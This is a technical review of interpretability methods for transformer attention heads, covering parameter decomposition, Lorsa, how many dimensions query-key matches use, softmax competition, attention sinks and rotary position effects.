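To find one, it trains a helper network that gives each piece a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token. The importance is the lowest strength the piece may take, so a piece at 1 must stay at full strength, one at 0.4 may take any strength from 40% to full, and one at 0 may take any strength from zero to full. Training pushes the importances down while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same whichever permitted strengths the pieces take. An extra penalty on pieces that are important at too many tokens discourages the method from merging unrelated computations.

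VPD also searches for the permitted combination of strengths that damages the output most, and trains against it. This adversarial step aims for mechanistic faithfulness, which requires more than a matching output. Removing all the unimportant pieces at once and checking that the output survives would be much easier, but it would not detect important pieces that cancel each other out. For example, if one piece adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, although removing either one alone would change the prediction.

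Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads each. They allowed 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. About 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. The attention layer they studied most closely was layer 1 (counting from 0). Its query matrix used 15 pieces, its key matrix 48, its value matrix 226 and its output matrix 97.

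### The QK circuit as pairs of pieces

In an attention layer, VPD splits the query and key matrices for all the heads together, so a single piece can extend over several heads. Each query piece c has one reading direction v_c, which all the heads share, and a separate writing direction u_c^h for each head h. Each key piece d has the same structure. Multiplying out W_Q and W_K and leaving aside the remainders gives

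   W_QK^h = Σ_c Σ_d v_c (u_c^h · u_d^h) v_dᵀ

The reading directions determine which tokens activate a pair of pieces. The middle number determines how much the pair changes the score in head h. So the same pair can raise the score in one head, lower it in another and have no effect in a third. With rotary position embedding, the middle number also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

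Like a QK attribution, this expansion turns an attention score into a sum over pairs, but the pieces in each pair come from the weights instead of from an SAE's features. Layer 1 has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, which form only 720 pairs. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept every piece but left out the remainders Δ throughout the model, the loss rose only from 2.71 to 2.72.

### Attention to recent tokens

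In layer 1, head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But several other heads in the layer also attend strongly to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one query piece (316) and one key piece (329).

The query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, but the strength of their interaction depends on distance. It is strongest when the two tokens are close together and becomes weak or negative when they are further apart. This holds in several heads, not only in head 1.

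When the researchers ablated query piece 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query pieces had no distinguishable effect on this attention. When they subtracted only the contribution of the pair 316–329 from the attention scores, attention to recent tokens disappeared. This test is more specific because query piece 316 also takes part in other behaviours.

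The heads that share this behaviour seem to use it for different things. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read from, and found about as much overlap as expected by chance, or slightly less. They regard this as weak evidence that each head carries forward different information from recent tokens. If so, one unit determines where most of the layer's heads attend, but the information moved differs from head to head. A single unit with one attention pattern and one output direction could not describe this arrangement, but several such units with the same pattern could.

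Query piece 316 also interacts with key piece 119, which is active on punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". This pair makes head 4 attend to syntax boundaries many tokens back, and heads 0 and 5 to boundaries only a few tokens back. Information about the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or detect whether a token is inside a quotation, but the researchers haven't traced how later layers use this information.

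Query piece 316 helps with either recent tokens or syntax boundaries, depending on which key piece it interacts with, so the unit with a single purpose is the pair of query piece and key piece.

Some behaviours are spread across fewer heads. Query piece 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and interacts with one key piece for "it" and another for "there", "here" and "it". Together they detect constructions like "it is" and "there seems", mainly in head 3 and to a lesser extent in head 5. They sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. In a model this small, such errors may well be part of the model's own computation rather than a flaw in the decomposition.

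### One-dimensional outputs and copying

Each SAE feature, Lorsa unit and VPD piece writes along a single direction. This suits a skip-trigram, which always promotes the same token, but it doesn't suit copying. An induction head can copy almost any token, and its OV circuit may use dozens of dimensions to do it. Kissane et al. found hundreds of separate features meaning "this token is next by induction". He et al. list three different units in one layer of Pythia-160M with the same description, "abbreviations in parentheses". In these cases the units are simple, but the explanation doesn't show that one rule covers all of them.

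Units could have larger outputs, but it is unclear how large. Jermyn and colleagues found no natural group size when they grouped multi-token transcoder features by head loading, or when they used an SAE that covered two layers. They suggest giving units a range of output dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues instead have a procedure for clustering their rank-one pieces into larger components, though they rarely needed it to interpret the pieces they studied.

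Splitting is less harmful if researchers can see what the units have in common. With Lorsa, they can at least see which units attend to the same places, because units in the same sharing group have the same attention pattern. SAE features don't provide this information, because an SAE has no QK circuit. A good description of copying might have two levels, with one rule for where to attend and a list of what the layer can copy from there.

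### The model's units or the method's

A learned unit may reflect the way researchers trained it as much as the model they trained it on. Lorsa and SAEs only have to match an output, and many different sets of units could match it about equally well. One warning sign is that the number of units depends on how many the researchers allow. Bushnaq and colleagues found this with transcoders on their model's MLP layers, where the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dictionary. With VPD, however, the number of pieces in use (counted somewhat differently from above) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when they varied the number allowed from half to four times the original.

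The adversarial training explains this stability. If VPD split one real piece into many narrow copies, only one copy would be important on a given token, and the adversary could turn on the others, whose outputs would add up and spoil the prediction. The result is good evidence that VPD avoids this kind of false splitting, but stable pieces can still be wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed signs in some decompositions that a single piece took part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of its input.

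The match to the original model is also far from complete. When the researchers kept only the pieces with an importance above zero, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. An adversarial search for a harmful combination produced a KL divergence from the original output of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. The researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but the 160-step result means that some supposedly unimportant pieces can together wreck the output.

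The VPD results may also not extend to larger models. Llama-3.1-8B, which Lorsa has been applied to since 2025, has more than 100 times as many parameters as the model in the VPD study. Nobody knows yet whether the adversarial search would remain computationally feasible at that size, or whether a layer with 32 heads would still reduce to a few dozen query and key pieces.

Researchers can avoid the question of whether the units are the model's own by building the model from readable units. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, passes each number in a head's value vector through a function that keeps it between 0 and 1, so it can act as a detector for one feature. Extra training pressure makes the detectors activate rarely and decisively. In models with 125 million parameters, 44% to 62% of these numbers became selective detectors, and the models performed about as well as a conventional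 one. Oskin trained each design from only one random starting point, so small differences in performance may be due to chance.

The change affects only what a head moves. Oskin leaves queries and keys unchanged, arguing that an attention pattern can be plotted and read directly. But a plot shows only where a head attends, not why, which Jermyn and colleagues consider the main unsolved problem. We also can't learn what the units are in the models people already use by studying models built this way.

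### A comparison on one head

The published results don't show which method finds the best units, because each group used a different model and a different measure of success. The numbers of active units aren't comparable either. A layer of GPT-2 Small needs at most 21 SAE features per token on average, and a layer of Pythia-160M uses 64 Lorsa units. But the SAE receives the output it has to reconstruct, while Lorsa has the harder task of predicting that output from the layer's input. A VPD piece covers only one of the four attention matrices, so a complete path from a match to an output involves at least four pieces.

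Applying every method to the same well-understood head would remove most of these differences. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small is a good candidate because McDougall and colleagues described its copy suppression before any of these methods existed. Their description is therefore an independent reference for checking each method's results. They also found that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect, so attributing the whole effect to it would be an overestimate.

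Each method would get the same text and the same number of parameters. Researchers could then test whether its units separate copy suppression from the head's other functions, and count how many units that takes. Copy suppression applies to most of the vocabulary, so the test would reveal methods that split one rule into thousands of units. Researchers could also check whether the units explain the head's attention as a match between a predicted word and its earlier occurrence. Finally, they could remove those units and see whether suppression stops while the head's other effects remain.

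Some of the work is already done. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small and found copy suppression features in them. Bushnaq and colleagues note that an earlier form of parameter decomposition has been tried on one layer of the same model. Lorsa would need to be trained again on GPT-2 Small, because He and colleagues found their copy suppression unit in Pythia-160M.

A test on one head could favour methods whose units stay within heads. Researchers could correct for this by repeating the test on recent-token attention in the 67-million-parameter model, where Bushnaq and colleagues showed that ablating one query piece affects several heads at once. If researchers using Lorsa found the same shared behaviour without consulting VPD's results, the unit would be much harder to dismiss as a product of either method.

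## How many dimensions a query-key match needs

A head with a single purpose may still need many dimensions to determine where it attends. Suppose a head attends from each mention of a name to an earlier mention of the same name, and only four names exist: Mary, John, Anna and Tom. If each name has its own direction n_i, of length one and perpendicular to the other three, the head could use

   W_QK = s (n_1 n_1ᵀ + n_2 n_2ᵀ + n_3 n_3ᵀ + n_4 n_4ᵀ)

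Two mentions of the same name then score s, and two different names score 0. This matrix has rank 4, and no matrix of lower rank gives exactly these scores. A rank-one matrix could use the sum of the four directions on both sides, but then every name would match every other.

The head appears to need fewer dimensions on a single prompt. If the text ends with "Mary", a QK attribution at that position contains one large term, which pairs Mary with Mary. The rank-one matrix s n_1 n_1ᵀ would produce the same scores there. Finding the other three dimensions requires prompts that cover all four names, so the rank needed on one prompt is only a lower bound on the rank needed over all text.

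A head can also use fewer dimensions than exact matching requires, because softmax mainly needs the right position to have the highest score. However, using fewer dimensions makes the head more likely to confuse similar things. For example, four names fit on a circle in two dimensions, each at a right angle to its neighbours. A name then scores s with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −s with the name opposite. Twenty names on the circle would be 18 degrees apart, so a name would score 0.95s with each neighbour. For the right name to score 3 more than its neighbours, s would have to be about 61, compared with 3 if the names were all perpendicular.

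### Counting singular vectors

The case for few dimensions rests largely on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any W_QK into rank-one terms:

   W_QK = Σ_m σ_m u_m v_mᵀ

The query-side directions u_m are perpendicular to each other, and so are the key-side directions v_m. The strength of each pair is σ_m. A score is the sum of at most d_head terms of the form σ_m (x_q · u_m)(v_m · x_k), apart from the usual scaling.

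Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, counted how many of the 64 terms matter in GPT-2 Small. They ran 256 indirect object identification prompts and examined cases where a head put more than half its attention on one token other than the first. They classed as noise the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less, and kept the rest. For example, if the terms are 9, 4, 1, −2 and −3, the last four sum to zero, so only the 9 is kept. They typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. The numbers were similarly small for a sample of general text.

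The number of terms differs between heads in a way that fits their known behaviour. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly uses one term. Head 8.6, which steers the model away from the repeated name, consistently uses about six. Head 3.0, which finds earlier copies of the current token, uses a broad range of terms, as one would expect if a head that matches four names were extended to the whole vocabulary.

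These are counts for one pair of positions at a time. When the heads are not attending strongly to a token, they also use a consistent set of terms, but a completely different one. The rule for noise can hide real contributions. In the example above, the 4 counts as noise, although removing it would lower the score from 9 to 5. Franco and Crovella worry that the rule may keep too many terms.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), by Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, gives theoretical and experimental evidence that a head's singular vectors tend to align with the features it uses, if the model represents those features linearly. Alignment can fail in the four-name head because its four strengths are equal. The decomposition is then not unique, and any rotated set of four perpendicular directions works as well. A single match on "Mary" could therefore appear as four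 terms, which would overstate the number of dimensions the match needs.

### Signals that cause attention

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, developed a method called ACC for finding low-dimensional signals that make a head attend to a token. Franco and colleagues refined it in 2026 as ACC++, which works as follows on the query side:

1. Choose a head and two positions between which it attends.
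2. Split the residual stream at the query position into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, then remove the largest contributors one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

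The key side works the same way, except that ACC++ accounts for all positions competing for attention. With rotary position embedding, it applies the rotation to the residual-stream vectors first, so it needs only one W_QK per head.

Across three tasks, most signals used a single singular direction. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a test checked whether the description fitted texts with a strong signal better than it fitted random texts. On indirect object identification, the descriptions passed for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 (2B). Three models are too few to establish a trend with size, but the result gives little reason to expect most signals in a large model to have short descriptions.

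A short list of signals may also leave out part of a match, because ACC++ stops once attention has dropped below a threshold. Suppose two independent matches each add 4 to a position's score, and the only other position scores 5. Removing one match lowers the first position's attention weight from about 0.95 to about 0.27. With a threshold of 0.3, ACC++ would stop there and report one match, although the head used two.

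The signals also vary between prompts. Head 9.9 in GPT-2 Small copies the right name to the output. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name, Kelly, comes second, and the head relies on a signal for the second item in a parallel pair. When the right name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In multilingual versions of the task, Franco and colleagues found that models reuse components across languages, but some signals are specific to one language. A head can therefore need few dimensions on each prompt but many more across all prompts.

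### Contrastive covariances

The method of Lee and colleagues looks for the dimensions behind one chosen property across many prompts. It works with the head's query vectors q and key vectors k:

1. Choose a property, such as whether an item belongs to the category that the prompt asks for.
2. Collect queries together with keys that match on this property and keys that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible.
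3. Average the matrix q kᵀ over each group and subtract:

   ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

4. Apply SVD to ΔC. The rank of the property is the number of singular values needed to cover 99% of the sum of their squares, and the corresponding singular vectors span its subspaces on the query and key sides.

If all four names were equally common, the four-name head would need three dimensions for its query-key match. The subtraction removes what the names have in common, and three dimensions can hold the differences among four names.

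Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads trained to match two hidden variables of known rank. It recovered both ranks when their sum was below the head dimension. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head packed them into overlapping dimensions, and the method no longer recovered the right ranks. Lee and colleagues suggest that heads can do this because softmax gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring key.

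They then applied it to Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, whose heads have 128 dimensions. In one set of prompts, the model must pick out the listed items that belong to a category, such as fruits. In another, the prompt states which of nine boxes holds each of nine objects, and the model must name the box that holds one of them, such as the jam. A head can find that box by the object's position in the list or by what the object is. To test each subspace, the researchers swapped the parts of two tokens' keys within it and measured how much attention moved from one token to the other.

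| Property | Rank | Effect of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 1 for each of five categories | Moves much of the attention, but not all |
| Order of the objects | Usually 2 or 3 | Moves some of the attention |
| Identity of the object | Usually 9 or 10 | Moves some of the attention |
| Order and identity together | | Moves most of the attention |

Swapping random subspaces of the same size had much less effect, so these dimensions help determine where the heads attend. But the rank of 1 for each category may follow largely from the method. Within a category, every query has the same target. If the queries otherwise vary independently of the keys, ΔC is the outer product of the average query and a difference between two average keys, which has rank 1 however the head works.

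The result for order is more informative because the heads used only two or three dimensions, although telling nine places apart could take eight by the same reasoning as for the four names. The rank for identity levels off as the researchers include more objects, which suggests that objects share dimensions too.

About 12 of 128 dimensions therefore account for most of the attention in the box task, but not for everything the heads match. When Lee and colleagues divided the attention scores into contributions from order, identity and the rest of the query, part of the score remained unexplained. A researcher also has to know which property to look for, so the method can't show how many other properties the same heads respond to.

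### The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt

Kamath and colleagues found a prompt on which one dimension is not enough: "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Two independent matches draw the induction heads to "Sue". A query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle matches the same feature on the key side. The cross terms are weak. With invented numbers, the contributions look like this:

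| | Key: token after "Mary" | Key: name of aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" | 4 | 0.2 |
| Query: name of aunt or uncle | 0.2 | 3 |

In a rank-one table, every row is a multiple of every other row. If the diagonal entries are 4 and 3, the cross terms must also multiply to 12, or about 3.5 each if equal. Weak cross terms therefore imply a rank of at least 2. Kamath and colleagues call even this picture "a dramatic oversimplification", because other pairs contribute independently, including the pairing of the query-side bias with general features for names.

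The prompt shows that not every act of attention is a single match between two features. This is compatible with Franco and Crovella's finding that two or three terms are often enough for one pair of positions.

### QK diagonalization

Jermyn and colleagues used QK diagonalization to try to explain whole attention patterns with rank-one matches. In this method, each learned query feature interacts with only one key feature. The features are trained to reproduce the head's real attention pattern, with a penalty for having many active features.

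SVD already gives an exact answer of this form with d_head pairs, so the method is useful only if far fewer pairs are active at once. The team struggled to achieve this while keeping the normalised error at about 0.25 or below. In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the scores, however many features were available. In experiments on a single head, most of the other features were never active. In experiments on several heads, the others cancelled out, with half raising the scores and half lowering them.

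The induction features were often easy to interpret. Some handled induction on surnames, on words about spatial directions, or on syllables in words that begin with C or K. But the features didn't cover the rest of the attention pattern. The team thought the training set-up could be at fault, but suspected that no reasonable number of rank-one features can reproduce attention patterns. It therefore moved to higher-rank features, which have several numbers each for the query and the key and combine them through a dot product.

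This result and the small counts from SVD can both be right. Franco and Crovella explain the score of one token that already receives most of the attention. QK diagonalization has to reproduce the attention weights on every token, including the ones the head ignores, across all kinds of text.

### Single purposes that may need many dimensions

A head could need many dimensions because it serves several purposes that each need only a few. The harder case is a single purpose that needs many. Luger and colleagues suspect that a sum of one-dimensional heads can't approximate every real head well. They don't know whether most attentional features would fit in two to six dimensions or whether some need nearly the full head dimension. Researchers have interpreted features in the two-to-six range before.

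One of their heads in Haiku compares countries with cities, and its geometry resembles that of the four-name head with the sign reversed. They subtracted the average country query from each country's query vector and the average city key from each city's key vector. A country's query then had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of cities elsewhere, so the head attends to the city that doesn't belong. Their plot indicates that most of the individual values for cities elsewhere are also close to zero. If so, the match needs more than three dimensions, because a three-dimensional space can contain only three mutually perpendicular directions.

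Luger and colleagues propose the answer selection head as a possible example of a head with one purpose and a high rank, but their evidence is also consistent with a low rank. Several features mark content as relevant, and the head's key weights map these features close together. If the head treats them all as equivalent, a single "relevant" direction might be enough. If each kind of query matched only its own kind of feature, as each name matches only itself, the head would need many dimensions.

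Attributions on real text can't distinguish these possibilities, because the query feature for multiple choice and the key feature for sentiment never occur together. The strength of their match can still be computed from the weights. If it is about as strong as the matches within each task, the head is closer to rank one, but if it is near zero, the head matches the two tasks in separate dimensions and so needs more of them.

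Lorsa provides less direct evidence. Smaller queries and keys fit poorly, so He and colleagues infer that the QK circuits of attention units may be multidimensional. But many Lorsa units share each QK circuit, so a circuit might need many dimensions to serve all its units even if each unit needs only a few.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a 67-million-parameter model and found that one layer's query matrix used only 15 rank-one pieces for all six heads. This is the strongest evidence that query-key matches need few dimensions across all text. The rank of a head's W_QK can't exceed the number of query pieces it is built from, so if the decomposition is right, no head in that layer matches along more than 15 directions. It is unclear whether larger models also need so few, since they may have many more countries, names and categories to distinguish.

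### How many dimensions a head moves

The same question applies to the OV circuit, which determines what a head moves. Skip-trigrams need one output dimension and copying needs many, so we might expect two groups of attentional features, with many small ones for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying.

Jermyn and colleagues looked for these families by sorting their multi-token transcoder features into groups based on head loading, because a behaviour with many output dimensions should appear as a large group. Some groups had a clear theme, such as induction in code, predicting delimiters, or tracking position within a sentence or clause.

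The group sizes followed a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in size divided the number of groups by the same factor. For example, there might be 1,000 groups of about ten features, 100 of about 100 and ten of about 1,000. There was no gap between small and large groups. An SAE on the value vectors of two layers gave the same result, so restricting the transcoder to one layer probably hadn't obscured the boundaries between families.

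They concluded that output dimension varies continuously. Some induction features may move large parts of the residual stream while others move small parts, and some relatives of skip-trigrams may move a few dimensions at once. But group size is an imperfect measure of dimension. Unrelated behaviours of a single head, such as the line width head, could all fall into one group because they have the same head loadings. Researchers would have to separate these behaviours by what triggers them. A group of 100 features might also write within a space of only ten dimensions, which researchers could check by measuring the rank of the group's output directions.

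### Describing a high-rank unit

High rank doesn't always make a unit hard to describe. Head 3.0 in GPT-2 Small uses many dimensions, but one short rule, "attend to an earlier copy of the current token", covers its whole table of matches. A table of unrelated pairs, such as countries with their capitals and words with their translations, would need a separate rule for each kind of match, even if its rank were lower.

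Luger and colleagues would like someone to fully describe one high-rank feature in a way that holds across ordinary text. The QK description would need a rule for which query features match which key features, and how strongly. The rule would have to cover pairs that rarely or never occur together, because those cross terms distinguish one broad match from many narrow ones. It would also have to account for distance, the query-side bias, and the false matches that arise when a head packs many things into few dimensions. The OV description would need a rule for what the unit copies and what it omits.

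Researchers could test such an account by using it to build a replacement for W_QK. For a head that matches names, they could derive the rule from half of the names, build the matrix for all of them, and compare its attention patterns with the original's on text that contains only the other half. A list of the largest feature pairs from past prompts would fail this test because it has no entries for the new names. Nobody could yet build such a matrix for the answer selection head, because "relevant" doesn't specify which features count or how strongly each should match.

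## Competition between positions

A rule that reproduced all of a head's attention scores would still not explain where the head attends, because softmax divides a fixed total of attention among all positions. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the second score rises to 6, the first position's weight falls to 0.12. The first position's score is still 4, and a QK attribution would list the same feature pairs with the same contributions.

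### Priority logic

Luger and colleagues point out that a head can follow the rule "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by scoring A higher than B. Suppose A scores 8, B scores 4 and ten other tokens score 0. In a text without A, B gets an attention weight of 0.85. In a text with A, A gets 0.98 and B gets 0.02.

Analysing one query-key pair at a time can't reveal this rule, because B's score and its feature pairs are the same in both texts. A researcher who collected passages with strong attention would find some where the head attends to A and others where it attends to B, and might wrongly conclude that the head has two unrelated behaviours. Luger and colleagues have studied only individual pairs so far and don't know how often heads use priority logic.

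At least one head seems to use it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a first-layer head in Gemma 7B as an "if-else" statement. The head becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker at the beginning of the text.

If a head attends to A when A is present and to B otherwise, softmax makes that priority a matter of degree. When A's attention score is four points higher than B's, A receives about 55 times the weight, so 55 copies of B would together receive about as much attention as one A. A head could therefore favor A in short prompts but not in long ones. To test for this priority, researchers could remove A from a text and see whether attention moves to B. They would also need to check that B's score stayed the same, since removing A can change the residual stream at every later position.

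### Inhibition at other positions

Suppose the second position's score of 2 comes from one feature pair that contributes 6 and another that contributes −4. Without the −4, the score would be 6 and the first position would lose most of its attention. The −4 therefore helps explain why the head attends to the first position, but it appears only in the attribution for the second.

Kamath and colleagues have to search for such contributions by hand. In a text of 1,000 tokens, with 100 active features at each position, one head has ten million feature pairs for a single query position. Sorting them by size wouldn't be enough, because inhibition matters where a position would otherwise have competed for attention. Lowering a score from −2 to −10 has almost no effect if another position scores 4, because the lowered position had little attention to lose.

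Some heads may work mainly by inhibition. In the Haiku head that compares countries with cities, the foreign city probably gets more attention because the country's own cities score lower.

### Explaining the weight instead of the score

One remedy is to attribute the difference between two scores. This has an exact meaning, because the difference determines the ratio of the two weights:

   A(q, k₁) / A(q, k₂) = exp(score(q, k₁) − score(q, k₂))

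Contributions that are equal at both positions cancel, leaving only those that differ. But the researcher has to choose the competing position first, and the result doesn't apply to the other positions.

Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, compare a position with all the others. Their "relative attention" is the position's score minus the average of the other scores. It is a linear substitute for softmax, so it can be split into separate contributions. It is always positive when a position has more than an equal share of the attention, but it can also be positive when the position has less. In the opening example, the first position's relative attention is 3. When the second score rises to 6, the first position's relative attention falls to 1, which is still positive even though its attention weight of 0.12 is well below an equal share of a third.

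The average also counts all competing positions equally. If there are 1,000 of them and the score of one rises by 4, relative attention falls by only 0.004, even if that position now receives most of the attention weight.

ACC++, the later method of Franco and colleagues, attributes the attention weight itself. It uses integrated gradients, a technique that adds up small effects along a path. The path starts with all scores at zero, where attention is uniform, and raises them in proportion until they reach their real values. The credit for contribution i to the weight on position s is

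   credit_i = ∫₀¹ A_s(t) [c_is − Σ_j A_j(t) c_ij] dt

Here c_ij is what contribution i adds to the score of position j, and A_j(t) is the attention weight of position j when the scores are a fraction t of their real values. The sum inside the brackets accounts for competition, so a contribution gets credit for raising the score of s or for lowering the scores of positions that take attention from s.

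The measures give different results for the example with the hidden inhibition:

| Quantity explained | +4 at first position | +6 at second position | −4 at second position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First position's score | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Difference between the first two scores | 4 | −6 | 4 | 2 |
| Relative attention | 4 | −3 | 2 | 3 |
| Attention weight, by integrated gradients | 0.82 | −0.86 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

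The last total is the real weight of 0.87 minus the uniform weight of 0.33. Credit therefore depends on treating uniform attention as the natural starting point, which is questionable for a head that normally attends to the first token.

ACC++ ranks inhibition automatically, but it ranks what model components write along singular directions, not pairs of named features. On the key side, it treats everything a component writes along one direction, at all positions, as a single candidate, so its ranking can merge help for one position with inhibition of another. The same formula would work for feature pairs, since it only requires contributions that add up to the scores.

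Franco and colleagues report that the linear stand-in had added spurious components to their earlier circuits. For indirect object identification in Gemma-2 (2B), the average circuit shrank from 7,086 edges to 215 with ACC++. But ACC++ also defines its candidate signals more narrowly, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction came from handling softmax properly.

### Attention sinks

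In many heads, the first token receives the most attention, regardless of the text. Researchers call a position that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues, who found that a 15-billion-parameter model gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

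The most common explanation for attention sinks is that a head sometimes has nothing useful to move, but its attention weights must still sum to one. If the first token has a value vector close to zero, attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the paper's task, the first token contains no content, and the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token and zero everywhere else.

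The proof for a single layer is by contradiction. Suppose the head gives substantial attention to ordinary tokens at a position where it should output zero. Its value matrix would have to map those tokens to nearly zero, but the head uses the same matrix at the trigger, where it has to pass on their content. So a model with a small enough error must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. For a model with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. Ran-Milo also shows that ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, can solve the task without a sink.

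Sinks become rarer when heads have another way to output nothing, but they don't always disappear. *Softpick* (2025) compares sink rates, roughly the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token. By the stricter of its two measures, the rate was 34.9% with ordinary softmax, 16.4% with a version that lets the weights sum to less than one, and 8.8% with a learned sink, an extra score that takes up attention without contributing content. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) found that a learned sink absorbed the attention in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The need to output nothing therefore explains many sinks, but probably not all.

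It also doesn't explain why the sink is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to tokens being able to attend only to themselves and earlier positions. Every later token can attend to the first one, but no other token can change it through attention, so it provides a stable place to send unneeded attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* adds that sinks limit how much information the tokens exchange. Removing the beginning marker in Gemma 7B made attention spread much more smoothly over the text.

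Evidence on whether models without softmax form sinks is mixed. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) measures how much each earlier token influences each later output in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The first token's share grows with depth until it dominates nearly all the others in the final layers. Ran-Milo, citing earlier work, had said that Mamba models don't have sinks. The new result is compatible with his theorem, which shows only that softmax is sufficient to force a sink on certain tasks, but suggests that sinks can have other causes.

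A sink can also be useful. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish sinks that suppress a head's output from sinks that broadcast information. The two look identical in an attention pattern, but a suppressing sink has a very short value vector. A broadcasting sink has one of ordinary length, so the many positions that attend to it all receive roughly the same update, and together these updates have a rank close to one.

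Fesser and colleagues found both suppressing and broadcasting sinks in DINOv2, a family of image models. Replacing a suppressing sink's value with zeros made little difference, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted the model's later representations. Removing a broadcasting sink's contribution did make a difference. In an architecture with gates that let heads reduce their own output, suppressing sinks disappeared and broadcasting sinks became more common. This could explain some of the sinks that remain in language models with alternatives to softmax, but the experiments were on image models. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites related work arguing that sinks in models that combine images and text carry global information that affects the output.

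### When a head is inactive

A head can therefore attend strongly to the first token and still be active. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a first token whose value vector has length 0.1, and the other 0.1 to a word whose value vector has length 10. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the word one of length 1, so nearly all of the output comes from the word. A head can also spread its attention over many words and produce almost no output if their value vectors are short.

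Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 ways of detecting inactive heads in 14 models. They set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could remove more than 12% of the heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. The size of a head's output relative to those of other heads in its layer was the best criterion for eight models and among the top three for 13. Relying on attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads on average.

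They chose the heads separately for each input, so the result doesn't mean that 12% of heads are always useless. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) had already identified a head in Llama 2-7B that mostly attends to the first token on Wikipedia text but is active on code from GitHub. Removing it made predictions much worse on the code but hardly affected them on Wikipedia text.

*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing heads with strong first-token sinks one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B had little effect on MMLU scores. Some of these heads may still matter on text unlike exam questions, and other heads may compensate when only one is removed.

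For a head that is dormant most of the time, the sink's score acts as a threshold. If the sink scores 5, a word competing only with the sink gets a weight of 0.27 if it scores 4 and 0.95 if it scores 8. A full explanation of such a head has to cover what sets the sink's score as well as what the head matches. Franco and Crovella found signals that produce sinks during indirect object identification, on the key side in GPT-2 and on the query side in Gemma-2 (2B).

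### How distance changes a match

In models with rotary position embedding, the competition also depends on distance. *LeRoPE* (2026) describes the standard method, which divides a head's query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair at its own speed. For a distance of Δ tokens, the score before scaling has the form

   Σ_m r_m cos(θ_m Δ + φ_m), with θ_m = 10,000^(−2m/d_head)

where r_m and φ_m depend on the content of the query and key. In a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

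Suppose a match between a first name and a title depends on a pair of dimensions that turns by 0.1 radians per token, with φ at zero. If the match adds 4 to the score at distance zero, the same features add about 2.2 at a distance of ten tokens and subtract about 4 at 30 tokens. Matches that depend on slowly turning pairs change much less. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) argues that rotation may leave some of a head's dimensions of little use for retrieving information from far back. If so, the head has fewer dimensions for matching content than its size suggests.

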